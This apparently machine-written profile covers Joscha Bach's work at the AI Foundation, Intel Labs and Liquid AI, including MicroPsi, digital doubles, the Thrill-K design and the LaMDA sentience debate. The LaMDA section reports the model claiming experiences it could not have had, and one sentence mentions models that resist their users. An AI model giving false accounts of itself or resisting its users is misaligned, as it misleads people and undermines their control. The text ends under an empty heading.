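# Joscha Bach's industry roles at AI Foundation, Intel Labs and Liquid AI

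## Who Joscha Bach is and when he worked in industry

Joscha Bach (born in 1973 in Weimar, East Germany) is a cognitive scientist and artificial intelligence researcher. After many years in universities, he took three successive posts in American industry. The first was at the AI Foundation in San Francisco, which set out to make digital versions of people. He then joined a group at Intel Labs, the chipmaker's research arm, that combined neural networks with structured knowledge. From there he went to Liquid AI, a startup from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that builds compact neural networks from differential equations.

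In a 2024 conversation with the physicist Steve Hsu, released as Manifold's *Joscha Bach* (2025), Bach said he went to university to find out how the mind works and discovered that no single subject could explain it. Computer science felt closest to his own way of thinking. As a child he had a Commodore 64 with no software, so he had started by writing a text editor. At Humboldt University in Berlin he took philosophy as his second subject and attended the psychology and cognitive science classes that interested him at other nearby universities. He also studied in New Zealand. He received a doctorate in cognitive science from Osnabrück in 2007 or 2008, depending on the biography, and then did research at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics.

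His main technical work from the university years is MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture, meaning a software design for a whole mind rather than for one task. In MicroPsi, an agent's needs and emotions steer what it perceives, learns and does. According to CERN's speaker biography, *Bach, Joscha*, the project uses virtual agents in an environment to work out how emotion, motivation and cognition affect one another. Bach set out the theory in his book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*.

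Bach explained the role of motivation on a podcast that Intel recorded in July 2022, using the example of a newborn learning to feed. The baby has separate reflexes to seek when hungry, to suck and to swallow. Together they get milk into the stomach, and the pleasure of a filling stomach reinforces the whole sequence. The reflexes disappear once the baby has learned to feed. Their only purpose is to narrow the search, because there are too many possible movements for a baby to try at random. Bach estimates that people have a few hundred physiological needs and about a dozen cognitive ones, all competing. On this account, a designer gives a machine needs and a way to register success or failure, and the machine learns its own goals.

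### What kind of machine a mind is

Bach's engineering has a philosophical purpose. He told Intel's interviewer that AI is largely about "understanding what type of machine we are". He uses "machine" for any stable mechanism whose behaviour can be described as a series of states and the transitions between them, including organisms and the universe. On this view, a mind is software, a pattern in the activity of many cells that is real to the extent that the cells carry it out. If that is right, building a mind is a way of explaining one. He told Manifold that a decisive test of general intelligence would be whether a system can explain how general intelligence works.

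Bach's aim of understanding the mind through AI stayed the same from one employer to the next. In a biography from his AI Foundation years, he wrote of AI "as a lens to understand the human mind". The abstract of a lecture he gave while at Intel called AI a "daring, risky and extremely important philosophical project". In December 2024, when he was at Liquid AI, he announced a talk about explaining the mind by recreating it, and like the two earlier statements, the announcement didn't describe a product.

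### The three posts

| Organisation | Reported dates | Titles in use | Firmest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation | 2019 to 2021 | Vice president; VP of Research | Company announcement, 6 March 2019 |
| Intel Labs | March 2021 to January 2023 | Principal AI Engineer; principal researcher | Public lecture, 22 July 2021; Intel podcast, July 2022 |
| Liquid AI | From early 2023 | AI scientist; AI researcher; AI strategist; strategic adviser | Conference biography, 4 December 2023 |

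Only the first of these starting dates comes from the employer. The AI Foundation (2019) announced on 6 March that Bach and the researcher Delip Rao were joining as vice presidents. Bach would lead a team working on cognitive science, human behaviour and artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with human-level cognition. Rao's team would work on deep learning, language, speech and vision. Later biographies give Bach's fuller title, VP of Research.

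The Intel dates come from secondary profiles, but the sources that can be dated are consistent with them. VCLA's *Logic Lounge with Joscha Bach* (2021), the notice for an online lecture on 22 July 2021, lists him as a principal AI researcher at Intel Labs, and an Intel interviewer introduced him as a principal researcher there a year later. The longest version of his title appears in the heading of a speaker page from the German think tank 1E9, *Joscha Bach, Principal AI Engineer, Cognitive Computing, Intel Labs*. "Cognitive computing" was Intel Labs' name for research that joins deep learning with structured knowledge and reasoning.

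It is unclear when Bach joined Liquid AI. The only source for a start in February 2023 is Mesh's *Joscha Bach*, a profile from a contact-management app, which is inconsistent, listing him both as "Chief AI Strategist" and as holder of a "Research Fellowship". An undated podcast, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*, introduces him as a research fellow at the Thistledown Foundation. He may have held that fellowship between Intel and Liquid AI, or alongside one of them. The first firm date for him at Liquid AI is 4 December 2023, when SCAI's *Joscha Bach* (2023), a contributor page from the Singapore Conference on AI, gave his title as AI Scientist. The Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association at whose congresses he regularly lectures, also called him an AI researcher at the company that year.

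His later titles are in strategy rather than research. 1E9's *Joscha Bach* lists him as an AI strategist, and a biography reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation lists him as a strategic adviser. The earlier and later titles need not conflict, since a job at a young company can change quickly. In 2024 Bach said that he was helping with strategy and, to his regret, not writing code, which supports the later titles. The post has since ended, and he is not among the five people on Liquid AI's *Team* page.

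Several organisations never updated their biographies of Bach, so the word "currently" in them is unreliable. Foresight Institute's *Joscha Bach* still lists him as VP of Research at the AI Foundation, directly above a recording of a talk he gave in 2024. OECD's *Joscha Bach*, a profile for an expert group on the future of AI, still lists him at Intel Labs.

### Neural networks, transformers and scaling

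All three employers worked with neural networks, and Bach's opinion of the dominant kind gives a standard for comparing them. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant offset. A program sets the weights automatically during training. It compares the network's output with the desired one, measures the error (the "loss"), works out how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over many examples turns a network with random weights into one that recognises faces or continues sentences.

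The transformer is the network design behind most large language models. Its central operation, attention, relates every part of the input to every other part. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query with another word's key to score how relevant the second is to the first, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The word "it" can then take on information from the noun it stands for, however far back that noun is. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so a passage of 1,000 words has up to a million pairs.

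Transformers gave weight to the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI becomes more intelligent mainly through more computing power and more data. Bach describes the learning curve as logarithmic. In the simplest form,

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(data)

where a and b are constants. Going from one billion to ten billion words then buys the same improvement as going from ten billion to a hundred billion. Progress becomes expensive but predictable, and Bach thinks the predictability is what changed so many people's timelines. He offers no timeline himself, on the ground that he cannot put years on something people don't yet know how to do. After a conference in Vienna in 2025, The Recursive reported him as expecting AI's value to arrive, as the internet's did, though perhaps not on the market's schedule. He does want it to arrive: he puts humanity's chance of doom higher without advanced AI than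 with it, because he doubts that people can solve the problems ahead of them unaided.

### Why Bach expects a different algorithm

Bach told Manifold that he expects artificial general intelligence to run on "a different algorithm than a transformer". By his account, researchers spent most of the history of computing looking for a master algorithm that, once written, would improve itself and learn how to learn. Steady gains from ever more data are different, and he doubts that they describe what happens in people.

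One of his reasons is that people do not become much better at thinking by reading more, though reading does give them material to think with. He believes people also have a raw capacity, close to what psychologists call the *g* factor, that governs how many things they can keep in mind and how well they draw inferences. From this he concludes that a much "more sparse" form of intelligence exists. Bach seems to use "sparse" to describe an algorithm that needs far less data to get started, rather than in the common engineering sense of a network with few active connections.

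The comparison with people is suggestive but limited, because a human brain starts with structure shaped by evolution, not with random weights. Bach's own example of the feeding baby depends on that structure. Some of a language model's training data may make up for the lack of this inherited structure, in which case the gap between the two learners is smaller than the number of words each has read would suggest.

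His other argument is that the transformer is not its own "meta algorithm". Its inventors did not create it by running a transformer in their heads, so whatever they were running can do something more general, and he suspects more elegant. This shows that the brain works differently, but not that a transformer could never invent a learning algorithm, and Bach doesn't claim that it does. He says there is no proof that transformers are insufficient or that the scaling hypothesis is false. He knows of no limit built into trained networks, and he allows that present systems may be good enough to find the better algorithm by brute force. When Hsu raised rumours that scaling was slowing down, Bach did not rely on them. He said people had always expected a plateau and progress had continued.

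### The universality hypothesis

Bach doesn't rule transformers out because of the universality hypothesis, the view that different networks given enough data and computing power converge on equivalent internal structure. He first met it in the researcher Chris Olah's work on networks that process images, which showed that networks of different designs learn the same features in a similar hierarchy. Bach also cites an observation from Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT that such networks are organised similarly to the visual cortex.

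Bach then extends the idea well beyond vision. He suggests that if someone trained a network for long enough on everything that goes into you and everything that comes out, "you will wake up in it". He reasons that a model that produces the same outputs must contain a causal structure somewhat like the one that produced them in you, including whatever makes you intelligent. So even if a transformer is not the basic mechanism of intelligence, it could still learn that mechanism from examples.

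The argument is weakest where it infers similar structure from equal behaviour. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result every time. Bach accepts something close to this elsewhere in the same conversation, when he says that a system could behave like a human being at every level and have no experience at all. Such a system would match a person's outputs but lack part of what goes on inside the person. A defender of universality can reply that training does not pick programs arbitrarily, and that a network with limited capacity has to find compact solutions, of which there may be few. This is plausible for edges and textures in images but a conjecture for a whole mind, and Bach asked in the interview whether it was true.

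His two positions together are also hard to test by capability alone. If transformers stall, he expected a different algorithm, and if they reach general intelligence, they may have learned that algorithm internally. His claim that a system could become as capable from far less data can still be tested. Large models have become much more capable since Bach spoke in 2024, which counts in favour of the approach he doubted. It does not settle the matter, because another algorithm might have acquired the same abilities from a small amount of data.

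## The AI Foundation: digital versions of people

Rob Meadows and Lars Buttler founded the AI Foundation in San Francisco in 2017, according to ETCentric's *AI Foundation Plans to Scale Platform with Series B Funding* (2020), and Bach joined it in 2019. It worked in secret until shortly before September 2018, when it announced a first funding round of about $10 million. Buttler, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that its products would help to decentralise AI, but he wouldn't describe them. A second round of $17 million in August 2020 brought the total to around $28 million, by VentureBeat's count.

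The AI Foundation combined a company that sold products with a non-profit, an arrangement it calls a "dual-mission structure". It lists AI teaching and the filtering of malicious content among its philanthropic work. The two halves are not very separate, since four of the eight people it lists on its non-profit board, including both founders, also appear among its leaders. Such a board can direct charitable work, but it is a weak outside check on the commercial side.

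Buttler's stated goal was to give all seven billion people "their own AIs". The phrase covers both a digital double, which represents its owner to other people, and an assistant, which works for its owner. A teacher's double, for example, might talk to a million students. In 2020 the company was selling the double. It told VentureBeat that its platform would let people create AIs that "look, sound, and think like them without replacing their humanity". The look and sound were problems for graphics and audio engineers, but making an AI think like someone was close to what Bach had spent his career on.

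### What a digital person consists of

A digital person, in this sense, is software that converses as a specific human being, using their views, voice and face with their agreement. A general chatbot doesn't represent a particular person. A scripted avatar may look perfectly realistic, but a writer has fixed its lines in advance, so it can't answer questions the writer didn't expect. A deepfake is a synthetic recording that makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. The same rendering software can produce both deepfakes and digital people, which differ in whether the person agreed and whether the audience knows it is synthetic.

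Building one today starts with a language model, which estimates the probability of each possible next word given the words so far. On its own, such a model gives a generic answer. Engineers can make it answer as a particular person by training it further on that person's words, or by looking up relevant passages at the moment of the question. In the lookup method, a program converts every passage, and the question itself, into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. It then scores each passage d against the question q:

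similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line cancels out their lengths. A score near 1 means the two texts are about the same thing. The program puts the best passages into the model's input, and the model writes a reply based on them. If the person never addressed a question, the model will usually produce a plausible answer anyway, and the listener will take it for the person's opinion.

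A speech system trained on recordings then reads the reply in the person's voice, and a graphics system moves the lips to match. All this has to happen within about a second for the exchange to feel like conversation.

A person's consent has to cover the first recording session as well as which subjects the double may discuss, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how to withdraw it. The AI Foundation also told VentureBeat that people could use their AIs to "craft their legacy", which raises the question of who controls a double after its owner dies.

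### Digital Deepak

The company's best-known digital person was a version of Deepak Chopra, the physician and wellness author. Chopra showed it on stage at his annual symposium in late 2019, and the AI Foundation opened a waiting list that December. Digital Deepak was to answer questions about well-being, give personal advice, help users assess their quality of life and lead daily meditations. Chopra hoped to reach at least a billion people.

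The AI Foundation said that it and Chopra had trained the system to hold one-to-one conversations, and that early users' feedback would improve it. It did not specify the training material or the kind of language model. The announcement mentions Chopra's 90 books, an obvious source, only in his biography. Many commercial chatbots in 2019 still sorted each question into a known category and returned a prewritten answer. If Digital Deepak worked that way, it was closer to a scripted avatar than its publicity implied.

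AI Foundation's *We are Powering Digital Deepak, Dr. Chopra’s Own AI* (2019) describes Chopra previewing the system on Fox Business and chatting with it on *Good Morning America* about New Year's resolutions and his new book. Both subjects were predictable in late December, so the second broadcast was a weak test of open conversation. The company reported that people were excited but gave no user numbers, and excitement about a demonstration is poor evidence that anyone got useful advice from the product.

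The app did not last, and AI Foundation's *Portfolio*, a page with a 2025 copyright date, describes it in the past tense as the first mobile app to offer well-being guidance and meditations with an interactive AI. *Wellness leader Deepak Chopra launched an AI digital twin* (Mikhail, 2024) reports that Chopra went on to release a digital double that gives his advice on everything "from sex to spirituality". This double seems to be a separate product, since AI Foundation writes about its own version as finished.

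### Reality Defender

In 2018, the AI Foundation released its first product, Reality Defender, which looked for deepfakes and other deceptive media. LittleSis' *Reality Defender and AI Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship* compares it to virus protection. As a person browsed the web, it checked each image or video against known fakes. It automatically analyzed unfamiliar material for signs of alteration, and users could report anything that looked suspicious.

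Matching against known fakes is reliable, but it can't catch a fake until somebody has identified it. Automated analysis can catch new ones, but most of its alarms can be false when fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 videos are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. It will flag 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine videos, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be right. Any detector that scans everything a person sees has some version of this problem, which helps to explain why the company combined machine learning with human moderators.

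The AI Foundation also partnered with the Technical University of Munich, whose research on detecting manipulated images was meant to improve the tool. Bach's fellow vice president, Delip Rao, was more closely connected to this work than Bach was. Rao had founded the Fake News Challenge, which brought together more than 1,000 researchers.

It makes some sense for one organisation to both make synthetic people and detect them, because those who build the fakes know what traces they leave. But a good detector would also flag Digital Deepak, which was synthetic but authorised, so establishing whether the person shown consented requires some record of where the video came from.

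Reality Defender continued after the app ended and became a separate company. *Reality Defender*, a profile by the startup investor Y Combinator, names Ben Colman as chief executive and co-founder and describes a service that protects businesses and governments from fraud, including deepfakes in live calls. Its customers are therefore now institutions rather than people browsing the web. The AI Foundation still lists the company in its portfolio.

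### What the AI Foundation does now

The mission statement has hardly changed, but the AI Foundation now presents itself as a research group that builds companies. Its portfolio has one other active entry, 1mind, which makes AI sales agents that talk to potential customers around the clock. In June 2023 the foundation launched AI.XYZ, a service for designing a personal assistant that sends emails and schedules appointments, according to news items collected in Simplify's *AI Foundation*. AI.XYZ is not in the 2025 portfolio. Neither of these later products depends on copying a particular person, so the original idea of a double for everyone seems to have faded.

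### Bach as vice president of research

The AI Foundation asked Bach to use models from psychology to work out how people should interact with AI in "a new form of media", and how AI could understand and serve each person's purposes. The company planned to make his research on representing emotions central to its future products and to have his team publish its results.

The products show little sign of this. Digital Deepak appeared nine months after Bach arrived, and the company did not credit him with any part of it in either of its announcements. The documented statements about the organisation's direction are either Buttler's or unsigned. Bach kept some connection after he left, since the AI Foundation's team page lists him, with Intel Labs as his affiliation, on an advisory council that also includes Chopra.

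His interviews from 2020 don't fill the gap. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *#101*, released that June, only the host's introduction mentions the AI Foundation. Utility + Function's podcast episode *25. Joscha Bach* also introduces him by his job title, then lists his subjects as consciousness and whether the universe is simulated. Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach — GPT-3* reproduces the topic list for a third interview, which ran for more than two hours on the channel Science, Technology and the Future. The list doesn't include the company, but it does include conversations with an imitation Goethe and whether AI can share people's purposes. Both topics are close to his employer's business, but Bach approached them through GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released that year.

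Bach said little in public about the AI Foundation's products but a great deal about minds. He told Fridman that intelligence is the ability to make models, and that people fit everything they sense into a single model, which they call the universe. He said neural networks lacked such a unified model. His example was an old translation program that turned "a bat broke the window" into a German sentence about a flying mammal breaking the window with a baseball bat. A transformer avoids this mistake by tracking which thing a word refers to. But Bach said it lost coherence in longer texts because it did not yet understand that "everything that it says has to refer to the same universe".

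That criticism also applies to digital people, although Bach didn't make the connection, because a double that contradicts itself between answers no longer resembles the person it is meant to copy. In August 2020, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 72*, Bach said that GPT-3 kept a story consistent for much longer than GPT-2. He suggested testing such models on fiction like *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, where vampires kill a large share of the town every year and everyone carries on as normal. A reader has to recognize the one thing the writers changed and the consequences they deliberately left out. Language models have since become far better at staying consistent, so the flaw he described is no longer a strong reason to doubt that software can keep up a character.

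Bach thought neither GPT model was sentient, because neither had a unified model of the world that included itself, but nobody had trained them to have one. He was open to the possibility that a system could work out what kind of universe books describe using only the books and its own imagination, and he knew of no proof that it couldn't.

Bach also gave The Jim Rutt Show a rough estimate of the hardware a mind might need. He based it on the minicolumn, a small group of cortical neurons that he put at 300 to 400 cells, and reckoned that a brain has about 100 million of them. If each one acts as a simple learning agent, the whole might run on a few large graphics processors, perhaps $20,000 worth of equipment. Jim Rutt, the host, guessed a million dollars. Bach admitted that he was simplifying, possibly too much, and his figure depends on the minicolumn being the right unit, which he did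 not claim to know. He put the cost of training models like GPT-3 in the tens of millions of dollars, roughly what the AI Foundation had raised in total, so the company could hardly have afforded to build its digital people on a large model of its own.

### Imitating a person and modelling a mind

The promise of an AI that thinks like its owner sounds less strange if one accepts Bach's account of the self. He told Fridman that a brain cannot feel anything, but it creates a continuous story about a person who does, because the story helps predict what the organism will do. In his words, "you and me happen to be this virtual person". He compared this person to a character in a George R. R. Martin novel, who has feelings because the author wrote them in. If a self is a character, a different machine could in principle run the same character. Bach drew that conclusion himself when the conversation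 turned to death, saying that uploading is easy: "You make a machine that thinks it's you." He argued that only memories connect a person to who they were yesterday.

He also thinks that people can choose what they identify with. His example was the Dalai Lama, who, according to Bach, identifies with a form of government that passes from one person to the next and so survives the death of any one body. On this view, a digital Chopra might continue Chopra's role as a teacher without reproducing him as a person. The universality hypothesis offers further support, at least for a network trained on everything a person takes in and does.

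But a company building a double has only what the person published or agreed to record, which leaves out most of their memories and nearly everything they decided not to say. Many different minds could have written the same 90 books. A double trained on them would not meet Bach's condition for uploading either, because it would talk like Chopra without thinking that it was him.

The bigger difficulty is motivation. MicroPsi's agents act on needs, and Bach similarly described emotion to Fridman as a configuration of the whole system that sets things like its arousal and how widely it spreads its attention. A calm person thinks differently from a frightened one, but a synthetic face can look calm with no such state behind it. Bach made a similar point about people at a funeral, where a solemn face shows only that someone knows which expression to make.

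A defender of digital people could answer that a good enough model would infer the needs from the words, as a careful reader infers a character's motives. That can be partly tested. Ask the person and the double the same new questions, ask the person again a few weeks later, and compare:

fidelity = (double's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with themselves)

If the person repeats 80% of their own answers and the double matches 60%, the score is 0.75. A score near 1 on subjects the person had never discussed in public would be evidence that the double had captured how they think, though not that it had any needs or experience of its own. The AI Foundation published no such result when it launched Digital Deepak. By the standards of Bach's research, one can reasonably say only that the app imitated Chopra's public role.

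## Intel Labs: combining neural networks with structured knowledge

Intel Labs set up Cognitive Computing Research in June 2020, nine months before Bach's reported arrival. Its leader, Gadi Singer, had joined Intel in 1983. He had helped launch the first Pentium processor and had later run the company's AI products group. In 2012, he and his colleagues had founded a laboratory for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

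Singer (2020), in *Cognitive Computing Research*, acknowledged that deep learning was very effective at recognition, translation and recommendation, but thought it was reaching its limits. Networks were poor at explaining their answers, reasoning, and handling data unlike their training data. They also needed a lot of new data to learn a new subject, and they didn't keep learning once in use. Much of this is because a network's facts are spread across its weights, so any one fact is hard to locate, and retraining the network to correct it may disturb others.

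Singer's remedy was to add knowledge graphs and symbolic reasoning. A knowledge graph stores each fact as two things joined by a labelled relation, such as "Paris, capital of, France". A program can look up that record, show it to a user or correct it without changing the others. Symbolic reasoning applies explicit rules to the records to derive facts that nobody entered.

By October 2021 Singer had added an argument about efficiency, in an article reproduced as IN2P3's *No One Rung to Rule Them All* (2022). He observed that efficient systems in nature are tiered, and objected that large language models try to offer both broad knowledge and fast access at once. Computers are also tiered, keeping a little data in fast memory beside the processor and far more on a slower, cheaper disk. The objection is persuasive for rarely needed facts, such as the opening hours of a particular shop, but less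 so for grammar or inference, which a model needs for almost every question.

### The Thrill-K design

*Thrill-K Architecture* (2023) turns these ideas into a design for a whole system. Bach is the second of its seven authors, who submitted it on 28 February 2023, the month after the reported end of his time at Intel. It divides knowledge into three levels:

- Instantaneous knowledge is in the network's weights and produces an immediate answer.
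- Standby knowledge is in a structured store inside the system, such as a knowledge graph, and using it usually takes some reasoning.
- Retrieved external knowledge stays outside, in documents or databases, until the system fetches it.

The system hands a question on when its confidence in an answer is low. A simple model shows why this could save money:

expected cost = c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)c₃

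c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the resources each level uses, p₁ is the share of questions that the network answers, and p₂ is the share of the remaining questions that the store answers. Suppose the levels use 1, 10 and 100 units, and the network and the store each answer 90% of the questions that reach them. The average use is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 units per question, while a system that always used the third level would need at least 100.

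The saving is worthwhile only if the confidence score is reliable. If the network is confident and wrong, the question stays at the first level, and the system never consults the store or the web, where it might have found a correction. The paper doesn't measure how often this would happen, because it presents a design and reports no experiments. To test the design, someone would have to run the same network with and without the structured store and compare accuracy, computation and the number of confident mistakes.

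### One question at three levels

Singer's example, reposted in Decision Management Community's *Three Levels of Knowledge*, is a patient who asks a doctor whether two medicines are safe together. If they are a heart medicine and a common painkiller, the doctor approves them at once because doctors routinely prescribe the pair. If the second is a less common medicine for a lung infection, the doctor may never have combined them, but she knows how each works and can reason out an answer. If the second is a COVID-19 treatment approved last month, she has to consult studies she hasn't read.

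A program could handle the lung infection case with two records and a rule. The first record is that the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks an enzyme called CYP3A4, and the second is that CYP3A4 breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin. The rule is that if one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another, the second drug builds up in the blood. The program can conclude from these that the combination is dangerous, although neither record mentions both drugs. It can also show the doctor the records and the rule, which is the kind of explanation Singer found lacking in deep learning.

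The graph may be incomplete. If nobody had entered the enzyme record, the program would find no connection between the drugs, and a carelessly designed one might report that they were safe together. When it finds no connection, the program should search outside the graph. For the new COVID-19 treatment, it would fetch recent studies, and it could then save the findings as a new record so that the next doctor to ask would get an answer from the store.

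### Models that search

Current AI systems do much of what Thrill-K proposed, but usually without a knowledge graph. As with digital people, a program can add relevant passages to the model's input, but the model now chooses whether to search or to answer from its weights. Developers often train the model to make this choice through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outcomes.

Training models to make that choice has turned out to be hard. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier search agent, Search-R1, searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Searching still improved accuracy overall, with Search-R1 getting 39.4% of answers exactly right, compared with 27.6% for a model trained to answer from memory alone.

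Their own system, AdaSearch, separates answering a question from deciding whether to search. They first train a model to answer both with and without search. They then sample several answers from memory to each training question, label the question answerable if enough of them are right, and train the model to predict that label. In use, the model first reasons about whether it can answer from memory, then either answers or searches. This is close to Thrill-K's hand-off, and it gives the user a stated reason for each search.

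*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed how a model develops the habit of constant searching. A model rewarded only for correct answers had almost stopped answering from memory by the fiftieth training step, and eventually about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty for each search made things worse, because the model began to skip searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. The model's knowledge also changed during training, as the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

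To deal with this, Tang and colleagues ran each question with search switched off and on, and penalised only the searches the comparison showed were unnecessary. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy. The most accurate rival averaged 2.19 searches and 49.8% accuracy, so their model used less than half as many searches and was about one percentage point less accurate. Both research teams used small open models, and the exact figures may not hold for the leading ones. Still, the results suggest that Thrill-K's hardest component, a reliable judgement of what the system already knows, was left for others to build.

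*KbSD* (2026) addresses what a model should do when the evidence it retrieves contradicts its memory, which is another reason besides low confidence to distrust an answer. Either the evidence or the memory may be wrong, since web pages contain errors and memory goes out of date.

Other systems use the remaining parts of the design. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes R1-Searcher++, which learns the facts it retrieves so that it has to look up fewer later. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) includes a category of agents that navigate structured knowledge, so the middle level remains one option among several. Intel Labs also released its own retrieval tool, fastRAG. Intel says that looking facts up lets a smaller language model write the answer, without needing a huge one that stores everything.

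On an undated page, Intel predicted that AI able to understand language, use common sense and adapt to new circumstances would emerge by 2025, and that systems like Thrill-K would be in wide commercial use by the end of the decade. The timing of the first prediction was about right. But Intel also said on that page that ever-larger models trained on ever more data could not scale affordably, and those abilities came mostly from large trained models, later combined with search and other tools.

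### Group policy and Bach's part in it

Singer set the programme's direction. He announced it before Bach arrived, and in May 2021 he published his classification of the kinds of knowledge a machine needs in an article under his own name on Intel's website (Intel, 2021). The three levels also appeared in his articles before the joint paper. Bach's co-authorship shows that he contributed to the paper and was willing to defend its argument, but not which parts came from him.

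The programme also left out much of what interested Bach. Intel's page covers language, vision, common sense and reasoning, but doesn't mention consciousness or the needs and emotions that drive MicroPsi's agents. Thrill-K's three levels could give an AI assistant for doctors information about drug interactions, but they include nothing that would give it a motive to help the patient recover.

### Cognitive and neuromorphic computing

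In 2022 Bach appeared in a dialogue at the Festival of the Future in Germany with Yulia Sandamirskaya, who led an applications team in Intel's Neuromorphic Computing Lab in Munich. Neuromorphic computing uses chips modelled on networks of neurons. *The Third Age of AI*, the Lifeboat Foundation's notice for the event, presents the dialogue as a meeting between her field and his. Bach's group studied how to organise a system's knowledge, while Sandamirskaya worked on neuromorphic hardware and networks suited to it.

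She explained her side on the podcast that Intel had also used to interview Bach. An ordinary computer moves data back and forth between its memory and its processor, which costs time and energy. Intel's research chip Loihi has 128 cores, each with its own memory, so the values that describe a neuron sit next to the circuits that update them. The neurons have no common clock. Each one adds up the signals it receives and sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, only when its total reaches a threshold. A simple version is:

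new total = λ × old total + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is 1 if that input has just spiked and 0 otherwise, each w is the strength of a connection, and λ is a number below 1 that makes old signals fade. If λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and each spike adds 0.6, then two spikes one step apart bring the total to 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14, and the neuron fires. If they come ten steps apart, the first has faded to about 0.21, the total is only 0.81, and the neuron does not fire. The neuron therefore responds to timing, and it sends no signal most of the time, which saves energy.

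Both approaches address continuous learning, one of the problems Singer had listed in 2020. Sandamirskaya's example was a household robot. A network small enough to run on the robot can't represent every object, so the owner has to be able to teach it a few new ones. Loihi can learn them by changing the connections between neurons while the robot works. A Thrill-K system could add a record to its store. The record is easier to inspect and delete than changed connections, but a robot also has to learn movements, such as how to push a plug into a socket, and those are hard to write down as facts.

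The approaches are compatible, since a spiking network could in principle be the fast first level of a system that also uses a knowledge graph. Sandamirskaya herself doubted that a single learning algorithm could teach a robot everything it needs.

### Sentience without consciousness

While at Intel, Bach spoke for himself about consciousness. Intel recorded and published his statements, but Sandamirskaya disagreed with him on the same podcast. She saw no place for consciousness in machines designed for particular tasks, and thought nobody could replicate it before understanding where it arises in biology. Bach saw no obvious technical reason people couldn't build a conscious machine, though he didn't think anyone had yet.

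In a July 2022 interview for Intel, host Camille Morhardt asked Bach how consciousness differs from sentience. He defined sentience as a system's ability to model its environment and discover itself and its relationship to that environment, and consciousness as the feeling of what something is like. Many philosophers use "sentience" for the capacity to feel, especially pleasure and pain, so Bach's usage almost reverses theirs.

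As an example, he suggested that Intel, his employer, could be sentient because it could understand its market and its own legal, organisational and technical structure through people in various roles. But he said that it has no experience of being Intel. Its employees experience being people who work there.

The example makes the distinction clear, but the argument that Intel isn't conscious is weak if, as Bach believes, a mind is a pattern in the activity of many cells. Bach is conscious even though no neuron experiences being Bach, so the fact that no employee experiences being Intel doesn't show that Intel isn't conscious.

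Bach's conductor theory would give him a better reason to deny that a company is conscious, although he didn't state this argument explicitly. He compares the mind to an orchestra of about 50 brain areas, which can play without a conductor but need one to stay coherent. Consciousness is that conductor, a process that directs attention and notices that it is doing so. A company has managers and reports, but perhaps nothing that does this for the whole company.

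### The LaMDA argument

A month before the interview, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had announced that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Google placed him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Lemoine published the conversation behind his claim in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), where LaMDA's replies describe sitting quietly in meditation every day and being constantly aware of its surroundings.

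Bach suspected that LaMDA was "deep faking consciousness", citing the meditation as evidence. LaMDA had no camera or other means of perception, so it couldn't perceive any surroundings. Its only environment was inside its own models, which didn't track anything happening at the time. He added that it wasn't even lying, because a liar has to know the difference between a lie and the truth.

The transcript supports him on the reliability of LaMDA's reports. Lemoine pointed out to LaMDA that it had claimed experiences it couldn't have had, such as being in a classroom, and it replied that it was trying to empathise. Lemoine and a collaborator had also combined several sessions into one transcript and edited some of their own questions. One of those questions assumed that LaMDA wanted people to know it was sentient, which encourages a language model to agree.

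But a false report about its surroundings doesn't show that a system has no experiences. Chalmers (2023) argues in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that a thinker with no senses could still have conscious thoughts, for example about mathematics or its own existence. Bach had accepted something very similar a few minutes earlier, when he said that people are conscious in dreams without access to sensory data. He even described consciousness as existing only inside a dream, and if that is right, the missing camera can't settle whether the system is conscious.

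Bach could reply that a dreamer's mind was built from years of perception, and LaMDA's was not. The difference is real, but he would then need to explain why consciousness requires past perception but not present perception. The example of dreaming doesn't show that LaMDA was conscious, either. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that a thinker without senses might also have no experience. Bach's argument still gives a good reason not to trust LaMDA's statements about its own consciousness. His stronger claim needs evidence about whether anything inside LaMDA did the conductor's job, and neither the transcript nor the lack of a camera provides that.

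According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Google had trained LaMDA to query an outside search system, so it wasn't entirely cut off from the world either. Search results don't let a model perceive its surroundings, but models that process images and sound come closer to doing so, and Bach's original argument doesn't apply to them in the same way. 1E9's *Are AIs already conscious?* (2025), the notice for a talk Bach gave that July, raises the question of whether models that resist their users and appear distressed are becoming sentient.

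### Ethics and shared purpose

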